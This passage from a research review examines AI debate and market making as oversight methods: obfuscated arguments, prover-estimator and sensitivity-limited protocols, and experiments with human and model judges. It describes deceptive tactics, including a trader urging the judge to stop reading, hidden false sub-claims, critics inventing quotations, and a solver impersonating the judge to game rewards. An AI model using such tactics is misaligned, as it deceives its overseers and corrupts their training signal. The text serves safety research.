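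A commenter called Ofer described a trader that prevents counterarguments from having any effect. Its first argument moves the judge as far as possible from the market maker's prediction and persuades the judge to stop reading, for example by warning that everything after it is an attempt at manipulation. Later arguments can't change the judge's mind, so the prediction stops moving and the procedure treats it as settled.

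Myopia makes this worse. A trader that planned ahead would have an incentive to keep the judge reading, because each further change of mind would earn it another reward, but one that optimizes only for the present step loses nothing by ending the conversation. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same problem.

Another commenter gave a cruder version, in which the judge reads "Run out of the room!" and leaves. Someone replied that the judge sees nothing until the models have finished. But the commenter pointed out that this doesn't help if the market maker predicts that the judge would leave, since that prediction is stable too.

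Wei Dai asked about questions that take people a very long time to settle. One example is asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries and still disagree on matters such as whether voting is rational, or what stops harmful ideas from spreading when everyone may speak freely. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the market maker will predict whatever the judge thinks at that point, which may depend mostly on the judge's background and temperament. This would do less harm if judges stayed uncertain until they had heard enough, but Wei Dai doubted that most people could.

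Continuing until the prediction settles avoids the fixed cutoff, but only for questions that settle during training. If every training question settles within 50 rounds, a market maker that predicts the judge's final view will give the same answers throughout training as one that predicts the judge's view after 60 rounds. The two will differ only on harder questions, where nobody has a settled answer to compare them with. If researchers discard questions that take too long, as Wei Dai suggested they might, the training set will contain none of these harder questions.

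Hubinger said he couldn't predict what a real network would do with such a question. If researchers just scaled up current methods, he guessed that the model would try to deceive its users. If it wasn't deceptive, it would probably be pursuing some odd substitute for the goal. If it did report the judge's view after some number of rounds, he expected its answer to be something like an average over many possible stopping points, with later ones less and less likely.

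Such an average would mostly miss the judge's settled view on slow questions. If the stopping points follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 rounds, fewer than 1% come after round 100. For a question that takes 100 rounds to settle, nearly all of the prediction would come from views the judge would later revise.

Wei Dai was thinking of urgent decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to join a system of government run by AI, or how to respond to extortion by a hostile superintelligence. Hubinger thought the concern was worth taking seriously. He hoped people could put off irreversible decisions while still working things out, though he said this might not be possible. He also hoped more capable AI systems would help, if people could get them to report honestly what they know. He presented market making as a goal worth training towards, and didn't claim that it solves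 the problem of questions harder than those in training.

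## Errors that consistent answers do not expose

Cross-examination fixes what a claim means so that the honest debater can attack it, and market making rewards the trader for exposing its own lies. Both methods need someone who can identify the false claim. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described arguments in which nobody can do this. The dishonest debater states each claim precisely and gives the same answer every time. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step.

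Irving and others had already warned that optimal play might take more computation than real debaters have. Barnes and Christiano found that people could create this problem on purpose. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one of these obfuscated arguments, in ordinary language, for every physics question their team was studying.

### A factor that nobody can find

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that is far too large to factor with known methods. The debaters disagree about whether it has any smaller prime factors.

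The honest debater says that it does. Fast tests can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors, so the honest debater runs one and proves in two steps that the test is reliable. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test always identifies composites correctly.

The dishonest debater says that the number has no smaller factors. It picks a number $X$ and also argues in two steps:

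1. There is no prime factor below $X$.
2. There is no prime factor above $X$.

It chooses $X$ so that the two claims seem equally likely. At least one must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If the honest debater could always tell which range contained a factor, it could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that.

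The honest debater can only say that one of the two claims is wrong, without knowing which. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable. If the judge rules against anyone who can't name the faulty step, the false argument wins. If the judge accepts the complaint, any debater can use it to defeat any long proof.

Checking individual claims doesn't help the judge much. Every claim the judge checks in the honest argument is true, but so is almost every claim in the dishonest one. If one claim in a million is false, a judge who checks a thousand at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

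Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then support the proof, while the failure to find a factor would mean little. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't check the whole proof, which also seems reasonable here. The arguments about physics had no such obvious sign of which side was right.

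### One false claim among a million

An example from formal logic shows how a debater can hide an error at any depth. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to prove a false statement $F$. It picks a statement $A$ that nobody can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both $A$ and that $A$ implies $F$. Together these claims prove $F$, so exactly one of them is false, but which one depends on whether $A$ is true.

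The debater can defend either claim in a similar way. To defend a claim $P$, it picks another statement $Q$ with a 50% chance of being true and makes two new claims:

$$Q\Rightarrow P \qquad\text{and}\qquad (Q\Rightarrow P)\Rightarrow P.$$

These two claims prove $P$.

| | $Q$ is true | $Q$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ is true | Both claims are true | Both claims are true |
| $P$ is false | Only the first claim is false | Only the second claim is false |

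A true claim therefore splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After $k$ rounds, a false claim has split into $2^k$ claims, exactly one of which is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. The judge can't object to the reasoning, because every step is valid. Twenty rounds give 1,048,576 claims, so an honest debater who guesses which half to challenge each time has less than a one in a million chance of reaching the false one.

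The construction needs a supply of statements that neither debater can settle. If the honest debater knew whether $A$ was true, it would know which half to challenge.

For ordinary questions, Barnes and Christiano suggest a looser method. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help prove the answer. The debater then repeats this process for the sub-claim. Eventually it will probably be defending something true. If not, it has many false claims that it may assume and can use to prove almost anything.

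Barnes has since become less sure of this recipe. In a 2025 comment, she said it plausibly doesn't work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised.

### Why honest arguments look similar

Judges could ignore obfuscated arguments if these had some distinctive feature. Barnes and Christiano considered two.

Consistent answers do not expose an argument that doesn't reflect how the debater reached its belief. But honest experts have the same problem. A physicist may know an answer from experience with hundreds of similar problems and still have to construct a completely different argument for someone without that experience.

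The other is length, in an argument where every step has to be right. Honest arguments can look like this too. The team drew two of them as trees, and each already had around 30 questions with less than half of the tree filled in. If a judge is 96% sure of each of 30 necessary steps and treats them as independent, they should be only 29% sure of the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano noted that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a final claim to favour the honest side, and thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

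A commenter suggested that the honest debater start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but expected it to fail when the expert's reason is a feeling that one approach to a problem is messy and another is clean. A judge who has never solved such problems can't check that feeling.

This is why Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which have proofs short enough to write out, rather than everything in PSPACE or NEXP. They thought this excluded many answers that experts are justifiably 90% confident in.

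They allowed for one other kind of trustworthy argument. It may be too large to check in full, but it can be wrong only if it contains many flaws, so a random check has a decent chance of finding one. Later protocols use this.

### Asking a copy that hasn't seen the debate

Ordinary cross-examination does little against an obfuscated argument. A frozen copy of the dishonest debater will say every time it is asked that there is no factor below $X$, because it means something definite by the claim and doesn't know where the factor is. The NEXP argument avoids this problem only because it gives the honest debater enough computing power to find which half of the opponent's answers contains an error.

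The honest debater could instead ask about the conclusion. Suppose an inventor claims that a box produces electricity forever, and a physicist has to persuade a boss who knows no physics that it doesn't. The inventor plugs in a lamp, which lights up, and gives a long technical explanation. The physicist knows that the box can't work but can't find the mistake in the explanation.

In AI debate, the inventor and the physicist are the same model, so the physicist can ask a copy of the inventor that hasn't seen the debate whether any machine can produce energy endlessly. The copy will probably say no, and the physicist can quote this to the boss. Because the copy hasn't seen the debate, it can't tell which answer the inventor's side needs.

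This works only if the model knows the general principle and answers truthfully when it has no reason not to. If judges can rely on that, they may not need a debate at all. The usual answer is that judges don't have to trust the copy in advance. If debaters lose points for contradictions, one who answers truthfully everywhere has an advantage, so training should encourage truthful answers.

But a model could also learn to give the same false answer everywhere. How hard that is to sustain depends on the principle. A model that denied conservation of energy would have to deny it in thousands of other debates, including ones where the judge could run an experiment. Lying consistently about an obscure fact would be much easier. The method is therefore most useful for broad principles with many consequences that people can check.

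A quoted principle can also mislead. A heat pump may draw one kilowatt of electricity and deliver three kilowatts of heat, because the other two come from the air outside. A copy of the debater that hasn't seen the debate would correctly say that no device can give out more energy than it takes in, so an honest debater defending the heat pump would seem to have contradicted itself.

The judge should therefore use the copy's answer to decide what to ask next. If the principle applies, the inventor's box must have another source of energy, and the inventor should be able to name it. If the inventor can't, the judge has good reason to trust the principle over the explanation. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 300 independent steps should be only about 5% sure that all of them are right, while conservation of energy has survived very many tests. The judge would have less reason to trust the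 principle if the explanation had ten steps that the judge could check, and it was unclear whether the principle applied.

RSA-2048 is an easy case because a fresh copy of the model will answer that the number is composite, and quick tests support this. But sometimes a model's only basis for an answer is a pattern learned from data. A fresh copy will then give the answer without being able to justify it, and a judge can't tell whether a detailed argument against that answer is an obfuscation or a real discovery.

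### Letting the honest debater be uncertain

Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the error. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into sub-claims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe the method briefly in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* contains the full rules and proofs.

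In the corrected version of July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw picks "yes" with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the current claim into sub-claims.
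3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. Another random draw picks one of these combinations. A rule fixed in advance determines whether the main claim would be true in that case. The prover gains or loses points depending on whether it was right about the direction of the estimator's error.
5. The prover chooses a sub-claim, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the figure to test in the next round.
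6. In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Let $\hat p$ be the estimator's earlier probability, and let $z$ be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Apart from a weight that grows each round, the prover earns

$$a\,(z-\hat p),$$

where $a$ is 1 if it said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

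The estimator therefore commits to a set of probabilities that must agree from one round to the next and finally with the judge, but it never has to identify which sub-claim is false.

RSA-2048 shows why this helps. The smaller of its two factors is below its square root, so a dishonest prover could split the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain that factor, and claim that none of them does. The estimator gives a 0% chance that the number is prime and a 90% chance that any particular range contains no factor, and it predicts that exactly one range does contain one. These figures are consistent. Every random draw includes one range with a factor, so the main claim is false in every draw, as the estimator predicted.

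The prover now has to pick a range and say how the estimator is wrong. If it says that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time, but it will lose 0.9 the tenth time, so its average gain is zero. It could do better only with information about where the factor is, and the estimator is supposed to have the same information.

The general proof shows that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes $2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims per round. That term is 64 with two sub-claims and over a billion with ten, so each round can have only a few sub-claims. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that consults the correct answers, which nobody could run in practice. So the proof shows that a good estimator exists,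 but training would still have to find one.

### What stability rules out

An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires its argument to be stable. If the estimator's probability for each sub-claim is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the chance of getting the main claim wrong must be at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is a limit set in advance.

Stability prevents a dishonest estimator from hiding a large error about the main claim as small errors across many sub-claims. For example, a true claim might depend on 100 sub-claims, all of them true. The estimator gives the main claim a 0% chance and each sub-claim a 99% chance, and says that exactly one sub-claim is false. These probabilities are consistent, and the one for each sub-claim is only one percentage point from the truth, so the honest prover gains very little by challenging any of them. In this example, $\rho$ is 100.

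The rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round so that exposing a lie late in the debate makes up for earlier losses. But this makes the reward for answering correctly at the start tiny compared with the rewards at the end. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of times the debate moves to a sub-claim. For $d=3$, $\rho^d$ is 64 if $\rho$ is 4, and a million if $\rho$ is 100.

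The 2025 preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using the separate probability of each sub-claim.

An honest prover loses if it knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the protocol giving no answer, so instability makes debate less useful but not less safe. This is an improvement on rules under which obfuscated arguments win.

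Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about how serious the problem is. She pointed out that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. A judge could always have avoided false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look similar, and the stability condition excludes proofs that need every step to be right.

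How much this matters depends on how many true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support an answer, because a majority vote can then be correct despite some errors. But the judge needs some reason to think the evidence is independent. Three news reports that rely on the same witness, for example, are not independent. Barnes also mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing translated texts. The model may translate well but be unable to give any compact argument for a particular translation.

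The method also assumes that the estimator knows whatever the prover knows. A commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two are copies of the same model or similar models, and that the prover shouldn't be able to hide anything if the estimator can also see the prover's reasoning or input. He agreed that this fails if the prover is a much stronger model than the estimator.

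Prover-estimator debate also loses some of the protection that cross-examination provides. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that a prover could define a term differently in different sub-claims. In the iceberg debate, a judge who saw only the claim that displacement increases might accept it, because it is true of the ice alone. An estimator who had given the claim a low probability would then lose points despite being right about the argument as a whole. At the end of the debate, the rules require a copy of the prover to supply the basic facts behind the last claim without seeing the debate. This makes those facts consistent, but it doesn't keep the meaning of terms constant in the claims above them. UK AISI hopes that a future protocol can combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

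### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that covers the same stable arguments. One debater, the defender, defends an answer by splitting it into sub-claims and saying which are true. If the other debater, the challenger, rejects the split as too sensitive to small errors, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues on that sub-claim. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last claim.

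Li and colleagues use the example of a statistical assumption that people would accept if most of the published papers on it were correct and supported it. Say there are 99 papers, and the defender claims that 66 of them are correct and supportive. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers are both correct and supportive, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A challenger who knows nothing about the papers and picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim.

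If the defender claims only 50 papers, a single false claim is enough to change the result. A challenger who checks one paper has a one in 50 chance of finding it, and would have to check all 50 to be certain.

| Papers claimed in support, out of 99 | False claims needed to fake a majority | Chance that one random check finds one | Chance in ten random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 41 | 46% | more than 99% |
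| 66 | 17 | 26% | 95% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 68% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 18% |

The protocol lets the challenger reject the claim of 50 papers without checking any of them. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on fuzzy human judgements and would change if one of those judgements were wrong.

The challenger needs a measure of sensitivity that also works for arguments other than majority votes. It gives each sub-claim a weight $t_i$, chosen so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, the $\rho$ in the stability condition. The challenger then picks each sub-claim with probability $t_i/\rho$, so if the errors change the conclusion, it has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking one. $\rho$ is about 4 for the two-thirds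 majority and 99 for a claim that is true only if all 99 sub-claims are.

If each of $d$ rounds has a sensitivity of at most $\rho$, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch the false answer with 95% probability. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims in every round, checking all the final sub-claims after three rounds would take 970,299 checks.

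These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. An honest defender who has a suitable argument, and can answer each sub-claim, wins whatever the challenger does. An honest challenger has the stated chance of catching a false answer on each individual question, whatever the defender does. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant, because a player can choose it without predicting the opponent. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

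Both guarantees depend on the judge's verdicts being correct. If an honest defender has to win all 190 debates and the judge has an independent 1% chance of error in each, the defender has an 85% chance of losing at least once. With real judges, the protocol would have to allow some losses, which would also make it easier for a false answer to survive.

The formal-logic example also remains difficult. Each split needs both of its two sub-claims to be true, so its sensitivity is 2 and a challenger with a limit of 4 can't reject it. But after 20 rounds, the chance of catching the lie in one debate is again one in 1,048,576. A limit on sensitivity therefore protects the judge only if there are few rounds or enough computation to repeat the debate very many times.

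### A limit on any protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better in the same setting. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and all the final claims are different questions for the judge. Anyone who wants to reach the right conclusion with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, for $\varepsilon$ below one half, needs at least

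$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

human judgements. For the logic example and a 10% error rate, this is about 839,000. The bound holds even if the judge can see the whole argument and has an honest challenger to help.

The proof works because a checker who asks too few questions must leave some set of final claims mostly unexamined, even though changing their answers would reverse the conclusion. The checker then can't reliably tell a true argument from one in which those claims are false.

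Chen and colleagues describe a similar limit for a single prover. If the result depends on every human judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. They suggest making judgements more robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes, but it won't help if most people share a misconception.

The lower bound treats human judgement as an oracle. Li and colleagues think classical methods that use a computation's exact rules are unlikely to help, because applying them to people would require something like reading the code behind a person's judgement.

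Some arguments don't need human judgement at every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate for the rest. A computer could easily check a million steps of formal logic. But people would still have to judge an argument about whether a contract is fair, and a single badly worded clause might decide it.

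Barnes hopes for a protocol that recognises when debaters would know where an error was. Debaters discussing the proof that a primality test works can use mathematical concepts to see quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they have nothing similar to guide them when arguing about the factors of RSA-2048. A judge who could tell these cases apart could accept some long, sensitive arguments, because an opponent's failure to point out an error would be evidence that there was none. Barnes also thinks obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. Irving said that most experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and he wanted datasets designed to look for it.

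## Tests with language models and human judges

Most experiments since 2020 have tested whether debate helps a judge at all, and few have tested a particular rule for stopping a dishonest debater. Market making is the exception, because researchers have built simplified versions of it with language models. The broader experiments still help evaluate the other rules, since they show which tricks debaters use and whether judges check what they are told.

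### A market run by one model

Cameron Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a project for a 2024 course, showed that openly available models could act as agents in Hubinger's scheme, but Holmes had not yet added training or measured whether the method worked. Brendan Gho and colleagues measured accuracy in *From Competition to Coordination*, published in November 2025.

The same language model played both market maker and trader. The market maker read a question, made a claim, gave its reasons and stated a probability. The trader then wrote one sentence intended to move that probability as far as possible in either direction, "without making up information". The market maker judged the question again in light of the trader's arguments. This continued until the market maker had made ten judgements or its last three were within 0.2 of each other, so a question could end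 after only two one-sentence arguments. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the last judgement with that of the first.

They report results for 16 models: five GPT, seven Qwen3 and four Llama 3. The questions came from four benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples covers everyday dilemmas from online advice forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers general knowledge. ETHICS supplied separate sets of questions on commonsense morality and justice. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

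| Questions | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | -0.3 | +10.0 | -0.9 |

The paper gives the GPT average on justice as -1.00, but its results for the five models average -0.31. The published figure matches the average of the four models that got worse, without the one that improved.

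Despite the average gains, accuracy fell in 20 of the 45 combinations of model and question set outside the Qwen3 family. Llama 3's gain on TruthfulQA came mostly from its largest model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by about 1 point on average. The results table has no margins of error, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Gho and colleagues think mid-sized models benefit most, because small models can't use the arguments well and large ones have less room to improve. The results on the justice questions fit this pattern. Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters gained 18 to 20 points, while the smallest and largest gained about 1 point or less. But on Scruples, the largest Qwen3 model gained the most in its family, 13 points.

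The paper also reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more from its own starting point. This comparison is weak evidence because the paper doesn't describe the debates or list their scores.

The experiment also left out the main mechanism of Hubinger's proposal. It had no separate judge, so the market maker never had to predict anyone else's final belief. It involved no training, so the market maker couldn't learn that later arguments tend to expose a certain trick. The results show that some models become more accurate when a copy of themselves comments on their answers. It is hard to say how much the trader contributed, because the experiment had no comparison in which the model reconsidered its answer on its own the same number of times.

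The test also assumed that the trader would act in good faith. In the paper's sample prompt, the market maker puts the probability that washing dishes with dishwashing liquid is immoral at 0, so the trader can move the prediction only by arguing that it is immoral. A trader trained on Hubinger's reward would have an incentive to find such an argument, while the trader in the test had only an instruction not to invent anything.

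Training might lead a critic to ignore an instruction to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. Kenton and colleagues gave a critic this instruction in one version of their experiment, but rewarded it when the judge rejected a solution. By late in training, the critic rarely conceded and behaved just like one told to attack.

All the benchmarks used yes-or-no questions with known answers, so the results don't show how the method would do on open-ended questions, or with a trader that knows more than the market maker. Gho and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that nobody has explored how well the method works against deceptive traders.

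### What judges gained from asking questions

Experiments with human debaters resumed in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue over hard reading-comprehension questions. The judges could look at the passage for 90 seconds. Debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer debates and gave the debaters a bigger advantage. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, read a science-fiction story that the judge could see only in short, verified quotations. After each round the judge could comment or ask questions, then end the debate or accept a small penalty to continue.

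Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. In a consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 used few quotations and often repeated them, so that comparison is weak evidence about stronger debaters.

The main experiment didn't compare debates with and without questions, but the team's pilots had included debates without questions. In those debates, debaters weren't sure whether they had refuted a point, and an opponent could bait them into arguing about it again. Judges also had basic confusions that nobody cleared up. This is some evidence that questions help, although the team didn't measure the difference.

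Judges' questions were less effective against a dishonest expert with no opponent. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. One tactic was to claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, which a judge who hasn't read the story can't easily check.

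*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judges are more accurate when they can question the debaters. Two language models argued over a question about a story for three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations matched the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with only the question and the possible answers. In one version of the debate, judges could question the models after each round, and their accuracy was the same as in debates without questions.

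Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. The final phase had only 953 human judgements across several formats, so it could have missed a real difference of five points. The most common cause of a wrong verdict was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually with badly chosen quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story may not know what better quotation to ask for.

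*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a pilot with a model as judge, which also found no significant effect on accuracy from questioning the debaters. As in Khan and colleagues' study, the questions went to live debaters, not to frozen copies.

### How judges treated lies and changes of position

Michael and colleagues left out the rule that a proven lie loses the debate, to avoid punishing honest mistakes. Judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway.

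This sometimes hurt the honest side. Some honest debaters misread the story, and some dishonest ones persuaded the judge that their opponent had lied. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. In about two debates, or 8% of those that judges got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and been exposed. Two debates are too few to measure how much harm a strict rule would do, but they confirm that the problem occurs even when honest debaters are skilled.

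The team scored each debater by the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so earlier swings in the judge's belief didn't affect the score. Michael and colleagues expected debate to work much like market making if a model judge learned to predict its own final verdict, but they didn't train such a judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 study by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, has the closest thing to a commitment rule. Its prompts told each debater to keep to one line of argument that fitted a broader position. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which debated specific claims about little-known science and technology, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

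For example, one debater had to argue that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The debater's broader position was that supersonic aircraft had never existed, so the debater couldn't quietly accept that there was a market for them. Carro and colleagues added this requirement so that debaters couldn't use ambiguous wording to drift towards a shared view.

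Every debate had this requirement, so the rise in human accuracy after debates doesn't establish whether the requirement helped. Only the prompt enforced it, and a debater that broke it lost nothing unless the judge noticed.

Human judges did best when the researchers combined several judges' votes and weighted them by confidence. Measured this way, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Discussion among the judges after a debate did not improve their accuracy, with 63.0% right before the discussion and 62.2% after.

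When the researchers gave model judges no particular beliefs in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. A debate rule that works with human judges might therefore fail in training with a model judge.

### Debate as a source of rewards

In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment with mathematics problems, a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was both solver and critic. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ruled only on whether the final answer was right.

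Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution included such comments, and the solver's accuracy on new problems had peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Rewarding the solver for answers that a program had checked gave a peak of 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that peak and the one without a critic.

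The trained critic also learned to exploit ambiguity. For instance, it would argue that a problem hadn't said whether its numbers had to be real or could be complex. This swayed some of the eight verdicts sampled for each solution, but rarely a majority. The critic learned this milder form of the trick in the iceberg debate from the reward alone. OpenAI's question-definer could have settled the ambiguity, but a frozen copy of the solver couldn't have, because the ambiguity was in the problem itself.

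The critic used worse tricks when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and easily swayed the judge. A program like the one Khan and colleagues used could catch invented quotations, as could the numbered references in OpenAI's early-2020 rules, but neither would catch a real quotation used misleadingly.

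This weaker judge reached more reliable verdicts when the solver could answer the criticism, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. The solver also used its reply to attack the critic in bold type and capital letters, so the extra turn improved the verdicts but did not make the exchange more honest. A reply gave no advantage with the normal judge.

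Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The model was already good at the problems before training, and Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its private reasoning.

The Google DeepMind team also set solvers and critics from nearby points in training against each other, and saw no clear cycling between strategies. This is mildly reassuring for plain debate, but Barnes and colleagues' worry about a game that never settles concerned cross-examination, which this game didn't include.

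Elasky and colleagues studied the quality of the rewards without training a model on them. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its answer without a critic.

The judge's score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate improved the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no measurable difference for the other two pairs.

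In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge did less checking of its own. Without a critic, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, depending on the format. With a critic, that share fell to between 16% and 31%.

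Cross-examination could have the same problem, because a quoted answer from a frozen copy is one more statement for the judge to assess. The answer may expose a contradiction, but only if the judge compares it with the live debater's statements. A judge that only summarizes both sides could miss the contradiction.

Further exchanges after the critic's opening also made almost no difference. In the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. A rule that limits what debaters may say later can have little effect if judges base their verdicts on the opening statements. Later exchanges may matter more with debaters trained to win, as the benefit of a reply in Kenton and colleagues' weak-judge experiment suggests.

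### When the models may change their answers

Debate experiments usually require each side to defend the same answer throughout. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a cooperative alternative on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, selected because two strong models disagreed and one was right.

In the debates, each model defended its original answer for up to five turns. In the cooperative format, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weaker models judged both formats without asking questions. Their average accuracy was as follows.

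| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

After a debate, judges did no better than if they had picked one of the two models' answers at random. This is weaker evidence for letting models concede than it seems, because the judge had little effect on the cooperative result. The two models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

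The stronger model in each pair had been right on 64.6% of the questions before any discussion, so accepting its answer would have done slightly better than the cooperative format. The results differed between the pairs. For GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, accuracy was 67.6% with cooperation and 64.9% for the stronger model alone. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 56.5% with cooperation and 64.4% for the stronger model alone.

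A model's concession can be poor evidence that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer about 86% of the time when its current answer was right and about 87% of the time when it was wrong. If judges treated such concessions as established facts, as OpenAI's early-2020 rules allowed, they would often accept something false.

Irving and colleagues feared that debaters rewarded for cooperating might settle on a shared but false story. Here, models meant to seek the truth did sometimes settle on a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, judges were right only about 38% of the time after GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated.

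Jiang and colleagues assumed that both models were honest, and they changed both the models' goal and their freedom to switch at once. Their results therefore can't show which change mattered, or how either would work against a debater trying to deceive the judge.

### No test of frozen copies

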